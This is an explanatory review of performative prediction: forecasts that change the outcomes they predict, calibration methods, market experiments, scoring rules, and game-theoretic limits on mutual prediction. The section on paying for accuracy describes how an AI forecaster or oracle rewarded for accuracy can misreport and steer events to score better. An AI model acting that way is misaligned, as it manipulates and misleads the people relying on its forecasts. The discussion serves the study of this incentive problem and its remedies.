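The pollster could also find this number by trial and error if it published a series of forecasts. Each time it replaced its forecast with the result that forecast would have produced, the error would shrink to 30% of its previous size. But if the result fell by more than one point for every point added to the forecast, each correction would overshoot by more than the last, and this method would not find the fixed point, even though one would still exist.

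Other voters like to join the winning side. If only these voters reacted, and the result were 0.45 + 0.3P, the forecast that came true would be 64.3%. Researchers call this reaction the bandwagon effect, and the opposite one the underdog effect. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that findings differ on how strong both effects are, so the 0.3 is only an illustration.

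### Why a continuous reaction has a fixed point

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the 1954 result with a drawing of a square. The horizontal axis shows the forecast and the vertical axis shows the outcome, both running from 0 to 1. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains every point where the forecast and the outcome are equal.

We can now draw a line that gives the result for each forecast. It starts on the left edge at or above the diagonal, because the result can't be below 0, and ends on the right edge at or below the diagonal, because the result can't be above 1. If we draw it without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a forecast that comes true. The argument requires only that the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump.

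If people's reaction changes abruptly at some forecast value, there may be no fixed point, meaning no forecast that comes true once people react to it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing only if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 50%. The outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. A forecast of 50% or less therefore leads to an outbreak and a higher forecast leads to none, so every possible forecast is wrong.

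A contest can produce the same kind of jump. If the forecaster in matching pennies publishes the probability that its opponent will play heads and then guesses the likelier side, the opponent switches from heads to tails as soon as the forecast passes 50%. Only a forecast of exactly 50% can come true, provided both players then choose at random.

The cosmologist John D. Barrow objected in a letter to Times Higher Education that the theorem behind Simon's proof cannot be applied to discrete choices. Each voter does choose one candidate or another, so the vote share moves in steps, but in a large electorate the steps are small and hardly matter. If no step is larger than a hundredth of a point, some forecast will come true to within that margin. The objection is much more serious when a single official or opponent decides the outcome.

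Boeken and colleagues propose using conditional forecasts to avoid the problem. In their example, the forecaster can announce that a large outbreak will happen without distancing but not with it. Both statements stay true whatever officials do after reading them. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures for several levels of pollution.

A conditional forecast works only if its condition covers every way the forecast affects the outcome. A forecast conditioned only on official policy could still be wrong if people also stayed at home because the forecast frightened them. A conditional forecast also does not predict which response will occur, which is often what a forecaster facing an opponent most needs to know.

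### What the forecaster must know about the reaction

A forecaster can know that a fixed point exists without knowing where it is. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole relationship between forecasts and results, including how far people will believe the forecast.

In the election example, suppose half of the electorate ignores the forecast and votes as it would have without one. The result is then 0.675 − 0.15P, and the forecast that comes true rises from 57.7% to 58.7%. A pollster that still published 57.7% would see a result of 58.8%. The error is small because the reaction is weak, and a stronger reaction would make it larger.

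Palacio-Vera gives a case in which a forecaster's private forecast is correct while its public one is wrong. Everyone in a group does what they expect the others to do. The forecaster announces that seven eighths will cooperate, but knows that the actual share will be half of whatever it announces. Its private forecast of seven sixteenths is therefore correct. Publishing that figure instead would make it wrong, since the actual share would then be half of it.

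More information can also make correct public prediction harder. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a model of an entire economy under uncertainty. He found that even in well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986) was more optimistic in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, where he maintained that in most cases of self-defeating public prediction, at least one correct prediction exists in principle.

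### Several forecasts that would all come true

The opposite problem is that too many forecasts can come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the actual probability becomes:

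p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so the newspaper would be right if it announced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run. The 60% forecast is unstable because depositors' reactions to a nearby forecast move the actual probability further from 60%. If the newspaper announces 50%, the probability is 47.6%, and if it announces 70%, the probability is 71.8%. If it kept updating its forecast to the resulting probability, it would end up near 10% in the first case and near 90% in the second. Depositors would much prefer 10%, but accuracy alone gives the newspaper no reason to choose it.

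In Palacio-Vera's model, whether there is one fixed point or many depends on how people respond to each other. Drivers choosing between two roads want to avoid the crowd, while depositors who fear a bank run want to do what the others do. A group whose members follow each other will make any forecast come true if they fully believe it. A group with enough people who avoid each other has a single equilibrium. If people correct only part of their forecasting error each time, they gradually approach it even if they did not fully believe the forecast at first.

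When people follow each other, a forecast that comes true is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, imagines an economist whose worthless theory predicts that a sound bank will collapse. The economist publishes the prediction, customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank collapses.

Kopec shows how to measure the loss of evidence when a forecast makes an event more likely without guaranteeing it. In one example, three voters decide by tossing coins, and an analyst's theory is that the first will choose candidate X. X wins with probability 3/4 if the theory is right and 1/4 if it is wrong, so a win is three times as likely if the theory is right. Suppose the analyst announces that X will win, and the second voter responds by voting for X. The two probabilities become 1 and 1/2, so a win is only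 twice as likely if the theory is right. In another version of the example, the announcement turns a win into evidence against the theory.

### Forecasts that stay calibrated whatever the reaction

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a correct forecast can exist, but they gave no general method for finding it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a method that works even if a small change in the forecast can cause a large jump in how people react, and even if the forecaster does not know the reaction in advance. The method requires only that errors cancel out over many forecasts, not that each forecast match its own result.

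Perdomo defines this cancellation through a set of tests. Each test multiplies every error (the outcome minus the forecast) by a weight that can depend on the case and the forecast. The forecaster passes if the average of these products is close to zero. If all the weights are 1, the test checks only that the average forecast matches the average outcome, which he says was the requirement in the 1954 papers. Other weights check particular groups of people or ranges of forecasts.

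To pass the tests, he uses an existing method called K29, which works in rounds:

1. For any forecast it might publish, the method adds up its past errors. It gives more weight to errors from similar cases and similar forecasts.
2. If the sum is zero or positive even for a forecast of 1, the method publishes 1. Otherwise, if the sum is zero or negative for a forecast of 0, it publishes 0.
3. In all other cases, the sum is positive at 0 and negative at 1. The method searches between them for a forecast at which the sum is zero and publishes that.
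4. It observes the outcome, records the new error and starts again.

The method publishes a forecast at which earlier errors cancel, so a new error in either direction does not add to an existing bias. At the extremes, a new error can only reduce the bias. The total error therefore grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average error shrinks toward zero.

Step 3 uses the same argument as the pencil in the square. It requires the forecaster's own weighted errors to change continuously with the forecast, but people's reactions can change abruptly. The guarantee holds even against an adversary who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

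To make a forecaster for later use, Perdomo keeps the rule from every round and picks one at random for each new case. This version assumes that people keep reacting to a given forecast in the same way. For a single test, his formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the average error is at most about 0.08 after 10,000 rounds. The limit falls to 0.008 only after a million rounds. The computation is not much harder than for ordinary learning problems, in which predictions don't affect outcomes.

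The guarantee's value depends on the tests. In the Covid example, K29 with only the simplest test would alternate between forecasts of 100% and 0%. Every forecast would be completely wrong, but the forecasts and the outcomes would both average 50%.

With stricter tests, the method has to publish forecasts that are sometimes just below 50% and sometimes just above. A large outbreak then follows every forecast of 49.9% and no forecast of 50.1%. The errors cancel only because the tests treat these two numbers as nearly the same, and a reader who noticed the difference could predict every outcome.

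An opponent in matching pennies could also use that difference. If it saw a forecast of 50.1% heads, it would expect the forecaster to guess heads and would play tails. A forecaster that always guessed the side it rated more likely would pass the tests but lose every round.

### A calibrated forecaster with the worst possible error

Perdomo gives a simpler example of how little calibration can be worth. A forecaster predicts whether an event will happen and has no information that distinguishes one case from another. If the published forecast is 0.5 or less, the event's actual probability is 0.01 higher than the forecast. Otherwise, it is 0.01 lower.

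| Forecast | Actual probability | Gap | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1 point | 0.01 |
| 50% | 51% | 1 point | 0.25 |
| Just above 50% | Just above 49% | 1 point | 0.25 |
| 100% | 99% | 1 point | 0.01 |

No single forecast comes true exactly. But a forecaster that switches at random between 50% and a number just above it is calibrated, because it is too low half the time and too high half the time, and the errors cancel. Its squared error of 0.25 is essentially the largest that any forecast could produce here.

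Always forecasting 0% would reduce the squared error to 0.01. This forecast is off by one percentage point, as is a forecast of 50%, but it makes the event so rare that the outcome is easy to predict. Always forecasting 100% would work equally well, because the event would then almost always happen.

The calibrated forecaster could not learn this from its own data. In its records the event happens about half the time, so a constant forecast of 0% has a squared error of about 0.50 on them, twice that of its current forecasts. Only publishing the new forecast would show that it produces different data. Perdomo proves that calibrated forecasters of this kind are performatively stable, so retraining them on the data they produce gives no reason to change them.

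Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways a new forecast can reduce error. It can fit the current data better, which they call learning, or it can change the data so that they become easier to predict, which they call steering. Moving the forecast from 50% to 0% raises the error on the old data from 0.25 to 0.50, but the change in people's behavior then lowers it by 0.49, to 0.01, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

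Perdomo built this example to be extreme, with outcomes that follow the forecast almost all the way from 0 to 1. In the election example, the result stays between 45% and 75% whatever the pollster announces, so the pollster can influence it much less.

Squared error is also indifferent between 0% and 100%. If the event is a serious illness, the patients are not.

### Markets in which forecasts set the price

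Economists have built laboratory markets in which forecasts determine the price. *Reflexivity, Expectations Feedback and almost Self-fulfilling Equilibria* (Hommes, 2013) reviews these learning-to-forecast experiments. In each market, six participants predicted a price, and a formula they did not know calculated the actual price from their average forecast. They earned more when their predictions were more accurate. They saw the price but not each other's forecasts.

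A 2009 experiment compared two formulas that differed only in a sign. Leaving out small random shocks, they were:

self-correcting: price = 60 − (20/21) × (average forecast − 60)

self-reinforcing: price = 60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60)

The first formula resembles a market for a farm product, in which farmers who expect a high price grow more and push the price down. The second resembles a stock market, in which people who expect a high price buy and push the price up. Both formulas have the same fixed point, 60.

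| | Self-correcting | Self-reinforcing |
|---|---|---|
| Price if the average forecast is 81 | 40 | 80 |
| Error of that forecast | 41 | 1 |
| Time until participants agreed on a forecast | About 10 rounds | 2 to 3 rounds |
| What happened to the price | Settled at 60 within about 10 rounds | Kept moving above and below 60 |

Participants in the self-reinforcing markets agreed sooner, but on the wrong price. They had little reason to change their minds, because a forecast 21 points above the fixed point missed the actual price by only 1. In the self-correcting markets, the same forecast would have missed by 41.

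Under a simple forecasting rule, the sign of the feedback greatly affects how fast forecasts approach 60. Suppose everyone's next forecast gives 65% weight to the last price and 35% to their own last forecast. The distance between their forecast and 60 then shrinks by about 73% per round in the self-correcting market and about 3% in the self-reinforcing one.

Hommes reports simulations in which people switch to whichever rule has worked best so far. In the self-correcting market, more than 90% of them use the same rule within 20 rounds. In the self-reinforcing market, rules that extrapolate the latest trend do better, and they keep the price swinging.

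Other experiments simulated a market for a stock with a true value of 60, which participants could work out from the dividend and the interest rate. Some of these markets included computer traders that always forecast a price of 60 and traded more heavily as the price moved away from it. In the three such markets that Hommes shows, the price slowly approached 60 in one, kept swinging around it in another, and swung less and less in the third. In a market without computer traders, the price rose above 900, more than 15 times the true value, before it reached the researchers' limit of 1,000 and crashed.

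These experiments support the theory in one respect, by showing that a group of ordinary people can find a fixed point without knowing the formula, provided that wrong forecasts produce large errors. When wrong forecasts are almost self-fulfilling, small errors are not evidence that the group has found the fixed point.

People may not believe a public forecast. The experiments leave out this difficulty because the formula turned every forecast directly into a price.

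### Paying for accuracy can reward steering

A forecaster that knows it can influence the outcome may use that influence to make its forecasts look better. To encourage honesty, people often reward forecasters using a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which a forecaster expects the highest reward for reporting what it believes. But this is guaranteed only when the forecast does not affect the outcome.

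In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) includes a model in which the probability of an event moves part of the way toward the published forecast. Suppose the probability would be 70% without a forecast and moves a fifth of the way. A forecast of 70% is then exactly right and has an average squared error of 0.210. But the forecaster can reduce the error to 0.207, the lowest possible, by publishing 76.7%. That forecast is more than 5 points too high, because the actual probability rises only to 71.3%. The average error still falls because an event is easier to predict when its probability is further from 50%.

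The forecaster's incentive depends on how people react. In Chan's other model, a confident forecast moves the probability back toward 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay home. The forecaster then does best by reporting less confidence than it has.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where exactly one forecast would come true but the forecaster scores higher by publishing a different one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the highest-scoring forecast almost never comes true exactly, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. In their simulations with a squared-error rule, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

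One proposal for making advanced AI safer is to build systems, sometimes called oracles, that only answer questions and make predictions. If training rewards such a system for accuracy and its predictions affect the world, it can score better by influencing events. A company may also want its forecasts to influence events. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 survey of performative prediction, notes that firms with enough influence can use predictive models to steer people toward more profitable outcomes.

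One remedy is to audit whether the forecaster reported honestly. If audits in Chan's example impose an average penalty equal to the squared distance between the published forecast and 70%, the best forecast falls from 76.7% to 72.5%. He suggests combining audits with fixed pay to completely remove the incentive to misreport. But an audit needs an independent way to judge what the honest forecast would have been, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

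Another remedy is to change the scoring rule. For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can design rules that make the highest-scoring forecast as close as they like to one that comes true, if the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. They also show that some training methods, including repeated retraining, lead to forecasts that come true or nearly do, because these methods do not reward a forecaster for its effect on the outcome.

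Conditional forecasts do not solve the incentive problem by themselves. A forecaster scored only on what happens can still push people toward the response whose result is easiest to predict. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules fail for conditional forecasts too. They offer two solutions. When the forecast serves a single decision-maker, the forecaster's reward can depend partly on how well the decision turns out. Otherwise, the score can estimate how far the forecast was from the actual probabilities, so that making an event more predictable does not improve the score.

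## Can two capable players learn to predict each other?

Perdomo's method keeps forecasts calibrated even against an adversary who sees each forecast before acting. But in most contests nobody publishes a forecast, and each side has to predict an opponent who is also predicting it. Philosophers in the 1960s debated whether anyone could calculate what such an opponent would do. Game theorists later studied whether two players can learn to predict each other by playing the same game many times.

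### An agent that works out its own prediction

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described an agent who cares more about proving a prediction wrong than about which option she gets. She could protect herself by choosing at random among her n options, which leaves a predictor with a one-in-n chance of being right. In one of Scriven's examples, a country can concentrate its missile defenses on one city, where they stop an attack 75% of the time. If the attacker chooses at random between two cities, the defense works 37.5% of the time, and with five cities the rate falls to 15%.

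Scriven argued that the agent can do even better if she knows what the predictor knows. If this information implies that she will choose option A, she can work that out and choose B instead. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none. Keeping the prediction secret does not help the predictor, because she can calculate it herself.

The same reasoning applies to predicted frequencies. If the predictor concludes that she will choose from the first half of her options 70% of the time, she can choose from that half 30% of the time instead. Scriven thought the argument also applied to computers, because a programmer could easily give one the goal of defying predictions.

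Scriven allowed that a predictor can succeed if it has information the agent does not know about. Acting on that information tends to reveal it, so he advised holding it back until using it would bring a large gain.

### Who has enough time to finish?

*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) identifies a hidden assumption in this argument, that both sides can finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the agent will do, including any calculation she makes about the prediction, and the agent has to repeat the predictor's calculation. How much computing each side needs therefore depends on how much the other side does.

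Suppose each side needs 10% more computing than the other uses. If the agent can perform 100 steps, the predictor needs 110, but the agent then needs 121 to repeat the predictor's work. They can't both have enough. If the predictor has enough to finish, the agent runs out of time and the prediction succeeds. If the agent has more, the predictor can't finish and has to guess.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for any given predictor, there could be an agent who evades its predictions. Scriven needed the stronger claim that some agent could evade the predictions of every possible predictor. An agent with unlimited computing power would do so, but if the predictor's computing power were also unlimited, neither would ever finish calculating.

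The predictor also cannot solve this problem by reversing its answer to account for the agent's defiance. An agent with enough computing power reproduces the reversal too and defies the final prediction.

Scriven's argument is therefore little help to a person facing an AI with much more data and computing power than she has. She can still choose at random, but she can't count on working out the AI's prediction and doing the opposite.

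### Matching pennies for snacks

Players who meet repeatedly can learn from each other's past choices instead of simulating each other. They can also predict probabilities rather than exact choices. If an opponent chooses by tossing a fair coin, a forecast of 50% heads is correct, even though nobody can predict the next toss.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, showed that even this can be impossible. In their example, two players, whom we can call Ann and Bob, play matching pennies once a day for snacks:

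| | Bob plays heads | Bob plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays heads** | Bob buys Ann an ice cream cone | Ann buys Bob a coke |
| **Ann plays tails** | Ann buys Bob some chips | Bob buys Ann a milkshake |

Each player knows how much they like the snacks and dislike paying for them, but not how the other feels. For now, we assume they care only about the next round.

Suppose Bob has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds and has just played heads. Ann predicts tails, so she plays tails to match him. But if Bob is also good at predicting, he expects this and plays heads to avoid a match, which makes Ann's prediction wrong. The same problem arises whenever either player makes a confident prediction and acts on it, so they can both predict well only if at least one of them randomizes.

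A strictly rational player randomizes only when both options are worth exactly the same. If Bob thinks Ann will play heads with probability q, he must have:

q × (value of buying the cone) + (1 − q) × (value of eating the chips) = q × (value of drinking the coke) + (1 − q) × (value of buying the milkshake)

Suppose Bob loses 1 point if he buys Ann either snack, the chips are worth 1 point to him, and q is 50%. Heads is worth 0 to him on average. If the coke is also worth exactly 1 point, tails is worth 0 too, and Bob may toss a coin. But if the coke is worth 1.001, tails is better by 0.0005, and a strictly rational Bob plays tails every time he makes this forecast.

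Bob's forecast has zero probability of being the exact number that would leave him indifferent. He bases it on his initial beliefs and on what both players have done so far, so only a limited number of forecasts are possible in any round. Each would leave him indifferent only if his liking for coke had a particular exact value, and that liking could be any number in a continuous range. Bob knows his own tastes, but they cannot help him predict Ann, because she does not know them and so cannot base her choices on them.

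### The impossibility theorem

The economist James Jordan had already used this reasoning in 1993 for players who care only about the next round. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead, under these assumptions:

- **The game.** Two players repeat a zero-sum game forever. The game has finitely many actions, and every Nash equilibrium gives each action some probability, as in matching pennies.
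- **Unknown payoffs.** Before play begins, chance adds a small amount to each payoff or subtracts one from it. These amounts come from a continuous range and stay the same throughout. Each player knows the distribution but sees only their own payoffs.
- **Strict optimization.** Both players always maximize their expected payoff, given their forecasts. They can be patient or impatient.
- **Public history.** Both players see all past actions, and learn about each other only from these.

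Foster and Young put no restrictions on the players' initial beliefs or on how they learn. They measure success by how close a player's forecasts come to the opponent's intended probabilities:

average error = (1/T) × Σ |p_t − q_t|²

Here p_t is the forecast for round t, q_t is the set of probabilities the opponent actually uses, and T is the number of rounds. A player learns to predict if the average error shrinks to zero as T grows, which allows bad forecasts if they become rare enough.

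The theorem is that if the random changes to the payoffs are small enough, then with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium.

Patience makes the proof harder, because patient players could follow complicated plans that need no randomizing and might be predictable for a while. For matching pennies, the proof has three main steps:

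1. Suppose both players predict well over a long stretch. Each can secure an average of about zero by tossing a coin, and one player's gain is roughly the other's loss. Neither can therefore expect much more than zero.
2. If Bob were almost certain to play heads in the next round, Ann would foresee it and expect a clear gain. That contradicts step 1, so both players must randomize in every round of the stretch.
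3. To randomize for so long, Ann must be indifferent between playing heads throughout the stretch and playing tails throughout. If heads paid slightly more, she would no longer be indifferent. At most one exact payoff allows this, so the probability that she has it is zero.

The theorem rules out two strictly rational players who both predict each other well. Ann may still learn to predict Bob while he keeps misjudging her, and she could then profit from it. Even if both could predict well, neither would gain much, because good predictions on both sides keep both players' expected payoffs close to zero.

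Better initial beliefs do not remove the problem. Foster and Young consider players who update correctly on everything past play reveals about the opponent's payoffs. Their forecasts can be right on average across all the opponents they might be facing but wrong about almost every individual one. For example, if half of all possible Bobs slightly prefer coke to chips and half slightly prefer chips to coke, a forecast of 50% heads can describe the group well even though each Bob is certain to play one side.

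### What small mistakes change

The theorem depends heavily on strict optimization. If Bob values coke at 1.001, he loses an average of only 0.00025 points per round by tossing a coin instead of always playing tails. If he and Ann both accept losses this small, they can both toss coins and forecast 50%, which makes their forecasts exactly right and their choices almost optimal.

People are closer to these relaxed players. In the quantal response model, for example, someone choosing between two options that differ by 0.0005 points picks each about half the time. Language models may be closer to the strict players. The models in *Do Language Models Mix?* rarely mixed, although they were pursuing a larger prize rather than responding to a tiny difference.

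Small mistakes make mutual prediction possible, but they don't guarantee that players will achieve it. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* describes one way they might try. Each player forms a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, tests it frequently against recent actions, and adopts a new one when it fails. The players choose actions that are close to, but not always exactly, the best response, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to them.

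### Beliefs with a grain of truth

Eight years before the impossibility theorem, Kalai and Lehrer proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) that rational players can learn to predict each other. Their players start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the strategies that best predicted what happened. If each player initially gives some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are using, their forecasts become accurate and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists say such beliefs contain a "grain of truth."

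A player can learn to predict an opponent even if the opponent's actual strategy seemed unlikely at first. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 1% chance that Ann will alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads, and a 99% chance that she will toss a fair coin each round. If she does alternate, each round doubles the odds he gives to alternation, and after ten rounds he is 91% sure of it. If he had started at 0%, his estimate would have stayed at 0%.

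Predicting Ann is difficult because she also chooses her strategy in response to her beliefs about Bob. Each player's beliefs therefore have to include whatever strategy the other finds best.

In some games, two capable players can learn to predict each other. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until some unknown date, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to this belief is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some probability to the strategy the other actually uses. The players end up either cooperating forever or, after some point, both defecting forever. But if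 they also consider tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

### Why the truth is hard to include

The economist John Nachbar argued that such beliefs are hard to justify in many games, including matching pennies. His example in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) starts with two players, Ann and Bob, who each believe that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability. If Bob did play this way, Ann would eventually learn his probability. But her best response is to play heads for certain when she thinks he is likely enough to play heads, and tails for certain otherwise, so she switches between them as her forecast changes. Bob switches too, so neither plays with a fixed probability and both players' beliefs are false.

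Each behaves as if the other were less sophisticated, like a player in a level-k model.

In Nachbar's general argument, every strategy Ann might choose has what he calls an evil twin, a strategy for Bob that would make hers a bad choice if she learned to predict it. If Ann follows a fixed pattern in matching pennies, its evil twin plays the opposite side in every round. Ann can think her pattern is best only if she is convinced that Bob will not play the twin. She cannot be convinced of that if she takes a wide enough range of strategies seriously, because the twin is among them.

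Ann and Bob therefore cannot have beliefs that meet all three of these conditions: each can learn to predict every strategy they consider possible, each player's best responses are among the strategies the other considers possible, and the range of those strategies is reasonably diverse. If their beliefs are diverse in the sense used by Nachbar (1997) in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not occur.

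In his 1996 draft of that paper, Nachbar also shows why players cannot prepare for every possible opponent. For any forecasting rule, he describes an opponent who plays left when the rule gives left a probability of 50% or less, and right otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points in every round. Players therefore have to rule out some opponents in advance, and Nachbar worries that ruling out the right ones already requires something close to an equilibrium. He claims only that caution and rationality do not guarantee that learning succeeds.

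Nachbar's theorem, unlike the one about snacks, does not depend on exact ties. In the 2003 paper, he proves that the conflict remains when players randomize and only approximately optimize. Near-rational players could still predict each other if they happened to start with suitable beliefs, such as that both will toss coins, but not if they started with beliefs as diverse as Nachbar requires.

The conflict is weaker when players want to be predictable, as when two people are trying to meet. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy they consider possible. He shows that rational learning can then lead to equilibrium in a class of games that includes coordination games.

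### Reflective oracles

The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. Ordinary computer programs are not enough, because a program that predicts a whole class of programs and responds optimally usually has to be more powerful than any program in the class, so it falls outside the class. If two players try to simulate each other directly, each simulation contains another and neither finishes, as in the dispute between Scriven and his critics.

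Leike and colleagues solve the problem in theory with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that a player can use to find out whether a program will output 1 with a probability above some number. The program may itself query the oracle, which could lead to a paradox. For example, suppose a program uses the oracle to find out which of its two possible outputs, 1 or 0, has the higher probability, and always gives the other. Either firm answer would then be false.

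The oracle avoids the paradox because it can answer at random when the true probability is exactly the number in the question. For this program, it gives each answer half the time. The program, in effect a version of Scriven's defiant agent, then outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers.

Players can use the oracle to choose their actions. Ann asks about a program that outputs 1 with this probability:

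(value of heads − value of tails + 1) / 2

Values range from 0 to 1. If heads is worth more, the probability is above 1/2, the oracle reports this, and Ann plays heads. If tails is worth more, she plays tails. If they are worth the same, the oracle may answer at random, which gives her a mixed strategy. Bob consults the same oracle, so his beliefs about Ann can account for its random answers.

The resulting set contains every strategy an ordinary computer could follow, as well as the best responses the players need. No computer could run the oracle exactly. A program could approximate it more and more closely, but could never calculate how close it was.

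*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that Bayesian players with a shared oracle will come close to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games whose rules they know. The 2016 paper had suggested this result but not fully proved it. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next round learn to predict each other's probabilities, but they cannot profit from this because both end up choosing each side about half the time.

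Players who do not know the rules may fail even when their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds and could do better by changing. But both players are convinced that any departure from their routine would probably earn them nothing from then on, so neither ever tries one.

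A method called Thompson sampling prevents this. From time to time, a player picks a hypothesis at random, favoring the more probable ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes the player explore enough to discover such mistakes. If all players use this method, the probability that each one's strategy is close to a best response approaches 1.

These results are consistent with the earlier impossibility theorems because they drop some of the theorems' assumptions. Nachbar assumed that for every randomizing strategy the players consider, they also consider a similar deterministic one. The oracle's set of strategies includes randomizing ones with no such counterpart. Foster and Young assumed private payoffs that could take any value in a continuous range. Wyeth and colleagues do not allow such payoffs, and the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions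 worth exactly the same.

The shared oracle is also a strong assumption, and Wyeth and colleagues admit that it is hard to see why all players would use the same one. They suggest it may be more reasonable for partly cooperative systems, such as members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Opponents in a contest have less in common, so the solution shows that mutual prediction is logically possible but gives little reason to expect it between them.

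### What an outside observer sees

Two players may fail to predict each other even when their average behavior looks regular. Foster and Young give the example of fictitious play, in which each player uses the frequencies of the opponent's past moves as a forecast and chooses the best response to it. In games like matching pennies, the overall frequencies of the players' moves approach the equilibrium, although neither player ever chooses at random.

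In a calculated example of matching pennies with equal stakes, Ann starts as if she had already seen Bob play 1.5 heads and 2 tails, and Bob starts as if he had seen Ann play 2 heads and 1.5 tails. Over the first 100 rounds, Bob plays heads 48 times and Ann wins 49 rounds. Someone who saw only these totals might think both were choosing at random.

Bob plays tails once, then heads 5 times, tails 9 times, heads 13 times, and so on, with each streak four rounds longer than the last. In the second half of the game, Ann's forecasts of heads stay between 43% and 58%. Bob's actual probability of playing heads is always either 0% or 100%, so each of these forecasts is off by at least 42 percentage points.

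An observer who always guessed that Bob would repeat his last choice would be wrong only 7 times in 99. The observer's guesses don't change how Bob plays because nobody reacts to them. If Ann acted on this pattern, her choices would change, and Bob, who responds to her choices, would soon play differently too.

### Why calibration is still possible

Perdomo's guarantee and the impossibility theorem can both be true because they use different measures of error. Perdomo's guarantee is about calibration, in which errors in opposite directions can cancel over many rounds. Foster and Young's theorem uses the squared difference between each forecast and what the opponent intends to do in that round, so errors cannot cancel.

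Suppose Ann forecasts a 50% chance of heads in each of 1,000 rounds, and Bob plays heads for certain in 500 of them and tails for certain in the other 500. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but each one is 50 percentage points away from the probability Bob intended. If Bob had instead tossed a fair coin each round and happened to get 500 heads, Ann's calibration would be the same, but her forecasts would have matched his intended probabilities.

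Stricter calibration tests can expose some of these errors. For example, if Bob alternates, a test that separately checks the rounds after he played heads would show that 50% is a bad forecast. Ann would have to learn the pattern to pass this test.

But stricter tests do not help against the opponent in Nachbar's draft, who reacts to the forecast itself. As in the Covid example, Perdomo's method would pass its tests with forecasts close to 50%, but each forecast would miss the opponent's next choice by about 50 percentage points.

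## What happens when a model is retrained on people who respond to it?

A bank that scores loan applicants or a website that filters spam faces thousands of opponents at once. Some learn what gets a favorable result and change their behavior, which makes the model's predictions worse. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data, but people then respond to the new model too. When their reactions are weak, repeated retraining reliably converges on a stable model, though that model may be far from the best one.

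### Applicants who can raise their scores

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the example of a school that selects its students. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so the number of books is a useful predictor. But books are cheap, and parents who learn that the school counts them can buy many that nobody reads.

In their model, the school first publishes its rule. Each applicant can then change her features at a cost, but the school wants to judge her by her original features. Acceptance is worth 1 to her and rejection −1, so she gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance, and she changes her features only if that costs less than 2.

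Suppose 1,000 applicants have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with at least 60 are qualified. Raising a score takes 0.1 units of effort per point, and getting in is worth 2 units, so nobody raises theirs by 20 points or more. If the school sets its cutoff at 60, everyone above 40 gets in, including 200 unqualified applicants. If it sets the cutoff at 80, qualified applicants below 80 raise their scores to 80 and get in, while unqualified applicants would have to add too many points. The school then makes no mistakes, although everyone knows its rule. But the 200 applicants with true scores between 60 and 80 have to put in an average of 1 unit of effort each, half of what they gain by getting in.

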